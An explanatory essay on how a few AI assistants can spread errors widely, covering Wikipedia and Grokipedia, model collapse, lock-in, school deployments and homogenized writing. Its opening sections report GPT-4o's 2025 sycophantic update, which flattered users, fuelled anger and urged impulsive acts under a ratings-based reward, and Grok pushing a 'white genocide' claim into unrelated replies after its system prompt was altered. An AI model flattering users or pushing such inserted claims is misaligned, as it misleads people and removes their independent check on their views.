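On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with and praised people too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

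While training this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked good on its own, together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

The update also passed its tests. None of them measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for the model prohibited flattery. A small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

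About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The GPT-4o update reached at most that many, since not all of them will have used the model in those few days. OpenAI hadn't announced the change in personality, but complaints spread quickly among users, AI experts and former executives, as VentureBeat (2025) reported.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had also seen the problem in its own monitoring. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before every conversation. This considerably reduced the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first and paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025). The episode lasted about five days.

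A planted story pushes everyone towards the same false belief, but a flattering model can push people in opposite directions, because two users who disagree may each hear that they are right. Both lose an independent check on their views. The flattery is hard to notice within a single conversation, where the answer may simply seem perceptive.

### The instruction that changed Grok

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, adding an instruction to give a particular response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok brought up the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

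There is no good estimate of how many people saw these replies. Grok answers in public on X, so far more people could have seen them than had asked it something. Users and journalists noticed within hours because the topic obviously had nothing to do with the questions. A change that affected only answers about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

xAI reversed the change and explained it the following night. It said the modification was unauthorised and had bypassed its normal review of prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, but it didn't name the person responsible. It promised extra checks and published Grok's system prompts, so that outsiders could see later changes.

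Despite these measures, Grok posted antisemitic content and called itself "MechaHitler" in July, after another change to its prompt. xAI removed the instruction that week, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Review procedures can stop a rogue employee, but they don't restrain a company that wants its model to take a side, a problem that also arises with owners of television stations.

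### Quick to spread, quick to correct

Both incidents stayed within one company's products. A change to a system prompt affects only the product that uses it, so xAI's change didn't change other chatbots. A change to the model itself can also affect products that other companies build on it. Its reach depends on whether those companies receive new versions automatically or choose when to switch. Planted pages can reach any product that searches the web, whoever makes its model.

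Sudden model changes are also easier to correct than planted stories. OpenAI could withdraw its update from every user within about a day because it controlled the model they were all using. No one can withdraw the Pravda network's stories this way. Viginum exposed the network in February 2024, and two years later it was still publishing in more than 80 languages. The closest equivalent would be for the few companies behind the main assistants to block its pages, which would protect most assistant users much faster than persuading thousands of websites to correct a story.

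Concentration doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Suppose five companies each serve a fifth of the public, and each makes one bad change a year that lasts ten days. The average person then spends ten days a year with a faulty assistant. If one company serves everyone and makes one such change a year, the average is the same. The single company causes less harm if having more users helps it find faults sooner. It causes more if people need a second, unaffected assistant to notice that something is wrong.

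Companies also correct an error faster when it is easy to notice. People complained at once about the flattery and the "white genocide" replies, but a subtle error on an obscure subject could last as long as the model is in use. Withdrawing a faulty version doesn't help people who have already acted on its advice, unless the company tells them which answers were affected.

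## Encyclopedias and models that learn from their own output

A company can withdraw a faulty model within a day, but it can't withdraw the mistakes people have already copied into other texts. If one of those texts is an encyclopedia, later models may learn the mistakes and pass them on. Wikipedia matters most here because developers train large language models on it and AI search summaries cite it more often than most other sites.

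Developers train models on Wikipedia, and readers then ask the models instead of visiting the site, which leaves fewer people to notice errors or become editors. Some of the remaining editors paste text from a model into articles, and developers train new models on those articles. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer against Wikipedia may therefore be unknowingly comparing it with text written by an older model.

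### Fewer readers

Wikipedia has more than 66 million articles in 342 languages, and people viewed them about 508 million times a day on average over the past decade, according to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% in a year, which it attributed to generative AI and search summaries. Bots viewed pages more than 88 billion times in 2025, nearly half as often as people do in an average year.

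The fall is steeper over a longer period. Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, found that Wikipedia lost 23% of its visits between 2022 and 2025, according to The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers. The article casts doubt on AI as the main cause and points to younger people, who scroll through short posts instead of reading articles.

The best evidence on how much of the fall is due to AI comes from *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026), which compares about 500,000 articles that exist in both the English and German editions of Wikipedia. Google turned on AI Overviews for all US users in May 2024 but didn't start doing so in the European Union until 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while most readers of the German edition live in Europe. After the US launch, average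 monthly visits from search engines fell by 15.7% for the English articles (from 4,222 to 3,559) and by 10.8% for the German ones (from 624 to 557). The English articles therefore had about 5.5% fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend. A comparison with the French edition gives 4.8%. Across English Wikipedia, a loss of this size is roughly 100 million visits a month.

The effect of seeing an Overview is probably larger than this, because many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States and Google showed Overviews for only some queries. But visits to German Wikipedia fell about two thirds as much as visits to the English version, without Overviews, which supports the doubts in The Signpost. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the use of search referrals as a measure.

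Losing readers affects Wikipedia's accuracy only if it leads to a loss of editors. The Wikimedia Foundation fears that fewer visits will mean fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, and it calls the decline "a structural shift" in its draft plan for 2026–27 (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026). There is less evidence that editing has fallen. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Lyu and colleagues (2025), which found that articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers after ChatGPT's launch than other articles did, but found only weak signs of reduced editing.

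### Machine text and the rules against it

Estimates of how much of Wikipedia is machine-written are old and uncertain. Researchers at Princeton University ran AI detectors on about 3,000 English articles created in August 2024, and the detectors flagged about 5% of them. They had set the detectors to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT, so about a fifth of the flagged articles could be false alarms. Some of the flagged articles promoted businesses or political interests. The share among all seven million English articles must have been much lower, because most of them are older than ChatGPT.

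In August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors allowed the rapid deletion of articles that appear to come from a language model. On 20 March 2026 they banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, after reports of AI text overwhelmed volunteers, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports a vote of 40 to 2. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions. Editors may accept a model's copyedits to their own writing if the model adds no content, and they may use a model to translate articles from other language editions. The German edition had already adopted a broader ban with a majority of almost two thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

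Since September 2026 Wikipedia's editing software has also warned people who paste in text containing hidden data from a chatbot, and a new filter looks for citations that a chatbot may have supplied. Neither will detect a chatbot's false claim if an editor rewrites it in their own words. The main protection against that is Wikipedia's older rule that claims need a reliable published source. The rule works only if someone checks the source and the source didn't get the claim from a model.

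### Greenlandic

English Wikipedia has enough fluent editors to check a translated article, but many smaller editions do not. Greenlandic has about 57,000 speakers. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (Jacob Judah, MIT Technology Review, 2025) describes the Greenlandic Wikipedia, which had about 1,500 articles when Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, took over managing it. Wehr found that people who didn't speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the articles, and that a growing number seemed to come straight from machine translation. One article listed Canada's population as 41. Wehr deleted most of the articles and later asked for the edition to be closed, and the committee responsible for Wikipedia's languages agreed in 2025.

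Translation programs do badly in Greenlandic partly because they have little text to learn from. The language also builds long words out of many parts, so a program often needs words that weren't in its training text. When an editor who can't read Greenlandic pastes a machine translation into Wikipedia, nobody notices the mistakes. A developer who later gathers Greenlandic text for a new translation system will probably include Wikipedia, since few other large collections exist, and the new system will learn the old one's mistakes as if Greenlanders had written them.

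The damage depends on what share of the text is faulty. A thousand faulty articles would make up two thirds of a 1,500-article edition but only one in 7,000 articles on English Wikipedia. Companies such as Google and OpenAI don't publish the Greenlandic text they train on, so outsiders can't trace a particular mistake from an article into a model and back into new articles. The faulty articles are well documented, but their effect on later translation systems is inferred.

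The size of an edition is also a poor guide to how many people wrote it. Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-largest Wikipedia, with 6.1 million articles in January 2025, but it has relatively few active users. Pew Research Center attributes its size to Lsjbot, a program by the linguist Sverker Johansson. Lsjbot fills sentence templates with facts from databases, so it doesn't invent words as a poor translator might. But if a model learns Cebuano from these articles, its training data will repeat a small number of sentence patterns millions of times.

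Wright and colleagues found that large models often follow English Wikipedia more closely than the local edition. This partly protects the models from errors in small editions, but it also means they miss facts that only local editors have recorded.

### Grokipedia

Wikipedia's editors can see and undo each other's changes. On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its model Grok writes and checks. Readers can't edit the articles, but they can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. In spring 2026 the site stopped processing readers' suggestions, and soon afterwards Grok stopped making its own changes. Updates didn't resume until September, so any error in an article in late April stayed there for months. In November the journalist Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that Grokipedia had two entries about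 him, one of which merged his career with that of a baseball coach of the same name.

Grokipedia took much of its first version from Wikipedia. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 articles, nearly the whole site, within days of the launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice that their content was adapted from Wikipedia. They also scored the similarity of passages from the two encyclopedias, using the same kind of measure that Jiang and colleagues applied to chatbots' answers. The average was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for the rest. Any two texts on one subject score fairly high on this measure, so shared mistakes are clearer evidence of copying. The phrase "Commissioned on 1996" appears in both encyclopedias' articles on an Indian power station, and the Grokipedia version has no notice.

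Someone who looks something up in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia will therefore often read the same text twice. Grokipedia's articles about elected officials and controversial topics differed more from Wikipedia's than its other articles did. Readers have good reason to want a second view on these subjects, but Grokipedia's comes from one company's model and relies on weaker sources.

Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the two sites using Wikipedia's list of publications whose reliability its editors have often discussed. Sources rated generally reliable made up 12.7% of Wikipedia's citations and 7.7% of Grokipedia's. Among articles without the notice, 11.7% on Grokipedia cited at least one source that Wikipedia has blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and Wikipedia never did. The list reflects the judgement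 of Wikipedia's editors, whom Musk accuses of bias, but Triedman and Mantzarlis got similar results with ratings from outside experts. Citations to the worst sites made up only about 0.03% of Grokipedia's total.

Studies differ on whether Grokipedia uses academic sources more than Wikipedia does. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic websites among the 100 that Grokipedia cites most, compared with two for Wikipedia. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) classified the citations in 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles and their Grokipedia counterparts, and found that academic and news sources made up a smaller share on Grokipedia. The same was true in September 2026 of 200 articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider essential. The results may differ because a list of the most-cited websites leaves out many academic sources, or because the studies looked at different articles.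 Grokipedia cites more sources per article than Wikipedia but fewer per 1,000 words, because its articles are much longer.

Other companies' chatbots cite Grokipedia. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often did so, and The Verge reported that Google's AI Overviews and Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and the search engine Perplexity used it for obscure or very specific questions. Few other pages address such questions, as with the data voids that the Pravda network fills. Grok's errors can therefore appear in answers from other companies' models that share no training with it. It is unclear how often this happens now, since Grokipedia's visibility in Google's results fell sharply in February 2026 and again in late summer. English Wikipedia's editors have rejected Grokipedia as a source, partly because citing it could mean citing Wikipedia's own text.

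### When models train on earlier models' text

Errors could become permanent if new models learned mostly from text written by older ones. Models trained this way can lose variety and accuracy, a problem called model collapse. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new version on text generated by the one before. The ninth version answered a prompt about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

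When models train on the output of earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this proportion perfectly writes 1,000 new pages. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens and the next model trains only on those pages, the fact is lost to it and to every later model trained only on its output. Real models lose rare material faster than this, because they tend to give the most common answer more often than it appears in their training text.

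The assumption behind the collapse is that each generation's text replaces everything written before it. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in the mix each time, the model got only slightly worse. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied the more realistic case in which new machine text joins the old human text, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* For a simple statistical model, they worked out how the error grows over n generations:

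| | Error after n generations, as a multiple of the first model's error | After 10 generations | After any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine text replaces all earlier text | n | 10 | No limit |
| Machine text joins all earlier text | 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 | At most 1.64 |

Each new batch of machine text makes up a smaller share of a growing total, so it does less harm than the batch before. The total must still include the human text, but that text doesn't have to be the majority.

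*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is less reassuring. It proves, for a related kind of model, that even a small fixed share of lower-quality machine text can stop further data from improving the model. The two results are compatible, because an error can stay within a limit without falling to zero. Developers can filter out machine text or give it less weight if they can recognise it.

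Human text can correct a model only about what was known when the text was written. An article from 2020 cannot correct a model about an election in 2028, so accuracy about new events depends on people continuing to write about them. This makes the number of active Wikipedia volunteers more important to future models than the amount of existing human text.

### When people stop looking for themselves

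Knowledge collapse is the shrinking of what a society knows as people rely on a narrow set of AI-supplied information, and it can happen even if the models keep their variety. Peterson (2024) modelled it in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, treating the truth about a subject as a spread of findings, with common ones in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Each person in the model adds one finding to public knowledge, either through ordinary research or, at a lower cost, from an AI that draws only on a narrower band around the middle. People gain more the further their finding moves public knowledge towards the truth. When AI cost 20% less than ordinary research, public knowledge ended up 2.3 times as far from the truth as when the costs were equal.

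The collapse occurs because AI is assumed to be unable to supply findings from the edges, and people fail to see what those findings are worth. Public knowledge recovers if enough people still seek out rare sources, and they have some reason to, because a rare finding becomes more valuable when fewer people have it. But as in Hedden and Raghavan's model of people choosing between two options, those who stop looking get no evidence of what they are missing. The width of the AI's band also matters, and Wright and colleagues' comparison of models with web pages suggests that it may not be very narrow.

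Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) start from a different problem, that people learn less when AI gives good advice. In their model, decisions depend on general knowledge, which everyone shares, and on knowledge of one's own situation. When people study their own situation, they also add a little to the shared knowledge. An AI that advises each person individually replaces this studying but adds nothing to the shared knowledge, so a more accurate AI can leave everyone worse off.

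In a simplified example, farmers must decide how to treat a crop disease. A right decision is worth 10 while farmers in general still understand crop diseases, but only 5 once that shared understanding has declined. Studying reduces a farmer's payoff by 2.

| AI tool | Right decisions without studying | Right decisions with studying | Does the farmer study? | Value to the farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
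| None | 20% | 60% | Yes | 4 |
| Weak | 50% | 80% | Yes | 6 |
| Strong, at first | 70% | 85% | No | 7 |
| Strong, after shared knowledge has run down | 70% | 85% | No | 3.5 |

With the strong tool, studying adds 1.5 to a farmer's result and costs 2, so each farmer sensibly stops studying. At first they all gain, but later they do worse than with the weak tool. Going back to the weak tool wouldn't help, because with less shared knowledge, studying would still add only 1.5.

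*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) critically appraises this model. It points out that nobody has measured how sharply people cut back on learning as AI improves, although the collapse depends on it. In the example, if studying cost 1 instead of 2, farmers with the strong tool would keep studying and the shared stock of knowledge would not run down. The paper also objects that the model sorts knowledge into fixed kinds and assumes that AI can't produce the general kind. If AI can add to the shared stock, the stock need not shrink. The paper cites similar alarms about earlier technologies as another reason for caution, and it considers the remedy that Acemoglu and colleagues propose politically unrealistic.

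Public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25%, which the appraisal counts as partial support for the first step of the argument. But this doesn't show that programmers know less. They may be learning the same things privately from a chatbot, in which case the people and future models that would have read the public answers lose out. The appraisal's preferred remedy is better collection of knowledge that people have checked, which is roughly what Wikipedia does.

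### The lock-in hypothesis

Lock-in happens when a belief or error becomes so entrenched that ordinary correction no longer removes it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots and their users can together cause lock-in even as new evidence keeps arriving. In their model, many users and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each user repeatedly takes measurements with random errors. The AI learns from the users' opinions and reports a combined estimate, which the users combine with their own measurements.

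The flaw is that users treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it already contains their own opinions. This is a form of correlation neglect. Suppose there are m users, the AI gives each user's opinion a weight of a, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of b, where a weight of 1 means as much trust as in one's own view. If one user becomes more confident, the AI's confidence rises by a times as much, and each user's by a × b times as much. All m users then pass their increased confidence back to the AI. Each round trip therefore multiplies the recycled confidence by

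m × a × b

If the multiplier is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and everyone's estimate approaches the truth as measurements accumulate. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially and outweighs new measurements. The earliest measurements have been recycled most often, so their random errors determine the result, and the group becomes more and more certain of a wrong number. All 15 simulated runs with a multiplier of 1.1 ended at a false value.

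Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak. With 100 users, lock-in requires only a little more than a tenth of full trust from users to the AI and from the AI to each user. But this assumes that the weight the AI gives each user stays the same as the number of users grows. If the AI instead averaged the opinions of its m users, each would have a weight of 1/m. The multiplier would then equal b, the users' trust in the AI, and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups grow. They also name forces outside the model that work against lock-in, such as people checking facts and AI systems gaining abilities from sources other than human opinion. Developers could also reduce the multiplier by accounting for the AI's influence on users' ratings and opinions.

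To see whether the same thing happens with opinions in ordinary language, they simulated 100 people with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano. Each simulated person started with a view taken from a Reddit debate forum on one of four questions, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the same model acted as an "authority" and summarised everyone's views, and the simulated people then updated their own. On all four questions, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. On one question, two opposing camps had almost entirely merged after 200 rounds.

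This is weak evidence about people. The simulated people and the authority were all copies of one model, so they may have converged on that model's preferences. They also received no new facts during the simulation, and Qiu and colleagues say the harder test is whether a group holds on to a false belief when evidence against it appears.

They then looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Software sorted the ideas in users' messages into a tree, from broad subjects down to specific concepts. A set of messages scored near 1 for diversity if its ideas came from unrelated branches and near 0 if they were almost identical. The main analysis covered ideas about morality, politics and religion. If newer models had absorbed users' earlier opinions and were reinforcing them, diversity should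 have started to fall faster whenever a new version replaced an old one.

On the main measure, this happened at all three version changes in the data. The overall trend was less clear, because diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5. When Qiu and colleagues tracked the most active 1% of users individually, all six diversity measures pointed to a loss after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

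Even a clear fall in diversity would not have shown that users had come to believe the same things. The messages show what people asked a chatbot about, and people may bring it a narrower range of tasks as they learn what it does well. Qiu and colleagues don't know why diversity dropped at the version changes, and they call the evidence preliminary. They suggest a randomised experiment in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's replies for only some users, which could separate the chatbot's influence from other changes at the same time.

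## Education: one assistant for a whole school system

A government or university can choose one chatbot for everyone it teaches, whereas most people choose their own. Singer (2026), a New York Times reporter, describes several such deals from late 2025. Microsoft agreed to supply AI tools to more than 200,000 students and educators in the United Arab Emirates. A Kazakh financial company arranged for 165,000 educators to get ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for schools and universities. xAI agreed to build a tutoring system on Grok for more than a million pupils in El Salvador. The deals involve different suppliers, so a fault in one company's model would affect schools in some countries but not others.

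When a country or university uses one assistant, it matters who can change its answers and who would notice a mistake. Pupils are less likely than adults to notice one because they know less about the subjects they ask about. They would normally check with a teacher, but the teacher may use the same model.

### Estonia

Estonia's programme, AI Leap, began in September 2025 and covers all 154 upper secondary schools. Its pilot year included about 20,000 pupils and 4,900 teachers. The pupils' app runs on ChatGPT Edu. The education ministry, university researchers and OpenAI adapted it, and a team at the AI Leap Foundation keeps revising its instructions, as Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. The foundation can change how the app teaches, but OpenAI makes the underlying model, and a new version of that model could change what the app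 tells pupils about any subject.

Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes the main check in a case study written with AI assistance. Estonian educational psychologists drew up 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as whether the app prompts pupils to catch their own mistakes, and the programme continuously tests the app against them. If a pupil requests an essay on the Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for. But an app could meet these criteria and still get facts wrong. The Estonian Language Institute's work on the models' cultural accuracy comes closer to checking content.

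The foundation also commissioned an independent risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, which identified 12 risks, according to AI Leap. One is that an outside supplier's app may convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Another is that a service the app depends on may fail and disrupt teaching. A domestic app isn't an easy solution, according to the assessment, because it might be worse and less secure than one that uses a foreign cloud service.

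Estonian law treats pupils' conversations with AI as private correspondence, so teachers can't read them without the pupil's consent. This protects pupils who use the app as a diary, which Thian reports is common. It also keeps teachers from seeing the AI's wrong answers unless pupils share them or repeat them in class.

By March 2026, 7,700 pupils had activated accounts on the app and just under half of them used it each week, so weekly users were fewer than one in five of the pupils in the pilot. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students already used commercial tools such as ChatGPT for schoolwork before the programme, so it didn't create their reliance on a few companies. It does give the state some influence over how one company's model behaves in school. Teachers also rely on these companies. In a survey of nearly 800 teachers this spring, 95% had used AI in their work, most of them ChatGPT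 and a third also Gemini, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht.

### California State University

California State University gives more than 470,000 students and 63,000 staff access to ChatGPT Edu. The first contract cost $17 million for 18 months, and OpenAI won it without competitive bidding, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026). In May 2026 the university renewed it for three years at $13 million a year, or about $24 per person (Local News Matters, 2026). About 47% of staff and students, or roughly 250,000 people, have activated their accounts, according to *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026).

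ChatGPT Edu offers higher usage limits and better security than the ordinary product, but OpenAI still makes the model and can change it. The university's main power is to end the contract. The university also has agreements with Google, Adobe and IBM, so students aren't confined to one supplier.

Much of the opposition has concerned money and consultation. *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the university renewed the contract while facing budget cuts, after more than 1,600 students, staff and alumni had signed a petition against renewal. An officer of the statewide student association told KPBS (2026) that the original announcement shocked her because she would have expected the university to consult the association. Lecturers on 23 campuses set their own reading and can contradict the chatbot, which gives university students a protection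 that school pupils often lack.

### El Salvador

In December 2025 xAI (2025) announced that it would bring Grok to more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador within two years. Seven months earlier, an unauthorised prompt change had led Grok to post replies about "white genocide" on X. A similar change to a school version could reach a million pupils, and children might be slower to complain than X users were. According to the business magazine Dinero, xAI said in the announcement that it and the government would set up systems for governance, auditing and safety, so these were not yet in place when the deal began.

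The programme has since become less dependent on one company. By September 2026 its tools came from Grok and two other suppliers, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, according to *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026). The government reported that 1,198 pupils from 171 pilot schools had scored about as well in reading, mathematics and science as the average pupil in Germany or Sweden.

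These results are weak evidence of Grok's effect. They cover only about seven pupils per school, all volunteers, according to Bitcoin News. El Salvador in English's *Nayib Bukele* (2026) reports that the government had picked schools that already had the basic infrastructure. The wider reform also included teacher training and new materials, and it began with ten schools in 2024, before the agreement with xAI, according to Estrategia & Negocios (2026). President Bukele has said that the AI tutors don't deserve all the credit. High average scores also wouldn't show whether the pupils had picked up the same mistakes.

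### Bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026, the two largest US school districts moved to restrict student use of generative AI. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, Education Week reported.

A ban stops a school system from giving every pupil the same assistant, but it doesn't stop pupils from using one at home. Ivo Visak, who runs AI Leap, argues that banning AI isn't an option when it is so easy to get. He told the teachers' newspaper that Estonian pupils in basic school, which the programme doesn't yet cover, already use AI on a massive scale (Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi*, 2026). If pupils in New York do the same, many of them will still get their answers from a few models, without the checks a school system could demand from a supplier. But a ban does keep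 some classwork free of AI, so teachers can see what pupils think without it.

### Style, ideas and mistakes

Two pupils who use the same assistant for essays on the fall of the Roman Empire may use the same stock phrases but make different arguments, or make the same argument in different words. They may also give the same wrong date for the sack of Rome in essays that otherwise have nothing in common. Similarities in style, ideas and mistakes each need separate evidence, and most experiments measure only style or ideas.

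In Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), about 300 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories were about a tenth more similar to one another. Because people wrote the stories themselves, the similarity suggests that their ideas converged as well as their wording, though a similarity score for whole texts can't fully separate the two.

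In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals, some with AI suggestions that appeared as they typed and some without. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans' in both style and content, rather than moving both groups towards a neutral middle. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions and Americans 19%. When an Indian participant typed "S" to name the film star Shah Rukh Khan, the tool might offer Scarlett Johansson.

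Colleges use admissions essays to tell applicants apart. *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity* (Moon, Green and Kushlev, 2025) compared 2,200 of these essays, some written by people and some by GPT-4. Each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay did, and the gap widened as the collection grew. Changing the prompts and settings did not close it. The finding applies more directly to applicants who submit a model's essay as their own than to those who write their own drafts and use a model to improve them.

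In *When ChatGPT is Gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effect lasts after students stop using ChatGPT. They gave 61 college students creative tasks over several days, let only some of them use ChatGPT, and then tested everyone again without it. The students who had used ChatGPT lost their advantage in creativity without it, but their ideas were still more alike a month later. The study had only about 30 students in each group, so it needs repeating on a larger scale.

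### Programming contests

Computer code makes it easier to separate style from ideas, because two programs can use different names for everything and still work the same way. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs published for 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to make the best predictions from a set of data. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026, spanning ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

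Burtch began with a detail that hardly anybody thinks about. Many programs make random choices, and programmers set a starting number, called a seed, so that others can reproduce the results. Any number will do, but many programmers choose 42 as a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Of the contest programs that set a seed, about 42% used 42 when ChatGPT launched, and 92% did in May 2026. The share had been growing by 0.3 percentage points a month, and afterwards it grew by about 1.2. (The paper gives the later rate as 0.92, but that is how much the rate increased.)

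Burtch then compared programs within each contest using two measures. One counted the words and pairs of words in the code, giving more weight to rare ones. The other used a model trained to find programs that do similar things. To check the measures, Burtch built test programs that combined five methods with five ways of naming things. The word measure grouped programs that used the same names, and the model grouped those that used the same method.

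For each measure, Burtch calculated the average distance between programs and the number of independent ways a contest's programs differed. The second figure uses the Hill-Shannon diversity formula, with p as the share of the variation in each direction.

| What Burtch compared | Level at ChatGPT's launch | Change in the monthly trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wording: average distance | 0.78 | −0.0017 |
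| Wording: ways of differing | 33.5 | −0.16 |
| Approach: average distance | 0.56 | Not significant |
| Approach: ways of differing | 25.2 | Not significant |

The change in the first row adds up to a fall of about 9% in three and a half years. Newcomers don't explain the change, because contestants who had been active before ChatGPT also began to write more similar code. Contestants' code converged most in routine matters, such as variable names and the commands for loading data or drawing charts. Their choice of machine-learning algorithms did not converge.

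Burtch's explanation is that people keep control of the choices they care about and leave the rest to the assistant. A contestant may tell the assistant which algorithm to use but not which random seed. Contestants' own choices therefore stay varied, while the choices they leave to the assistant converge on its defaults. Burtch cites a 2026 experiment with a similar result, in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing the range of their ideas.

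The evidence that approaches stayed varied is good but not conclusive. The margin of error for average distance is wide enough to include a fall as steep as the one in wording. The evidence from the number of ways of differing is stronger, because its margin of error includes at most a slight narrowing. However, contests in which more programs showed signs of AI-written comments had more similar wording and somewhat more similar approaches. The link with approach was about half as strong as the link with wording.

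Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals have missed. A pupil with an essay due tomorrow has much less reason to be original, and may leave both the argument and the wording to the assistant. Burtch expects ideas to converge more in settings like this.

### Does reasoning converge too?

In the opinion article *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) review research on language, perspectives and reasoning, and conclude that models make all three more uniform. This worries them because groups whose members reason differently can outperform groups of the most able individuals.

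There is strong evidence that polishing Reddit posts, news articles or personal essays with a model makes them more alike in complexity and makes it harder to predict the author's age, gender or politics from them. This has some benefits, such as protecting people from prejudice against their dialect, but it can also hide useful signs, such as the simplified grammar that may be an early symptom of Alzheimer's disease.

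The evidence on reasoning is weaker, because much of it concerns the models themselves. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which models gave uniform answers to questions on which people's guesses vary. In another test, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step made it four times slower to learn a classification rule with exceptions. Neither result shows that people who use the models come to reason alike. A study of brain activity found weaker connections between brain regions in people who wrote with a model, but that measures how hard each person was thinking, not whether they thought alike.

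The most relevant research they cite found that people who used ChatGPT for creative tasks produced more ideas in more detail, but the ideas were more similar from person to person. This is consistent with Doshi and Hauser's results on stories, and it conflicts with Burtch's conclusion only if people leave the same choices to the AI in both settings. Someone who asks for a story idea leaves the idea to the AI, whereas a contestant who asks for code to run an algorithm they have already chosen still supplies the idea.

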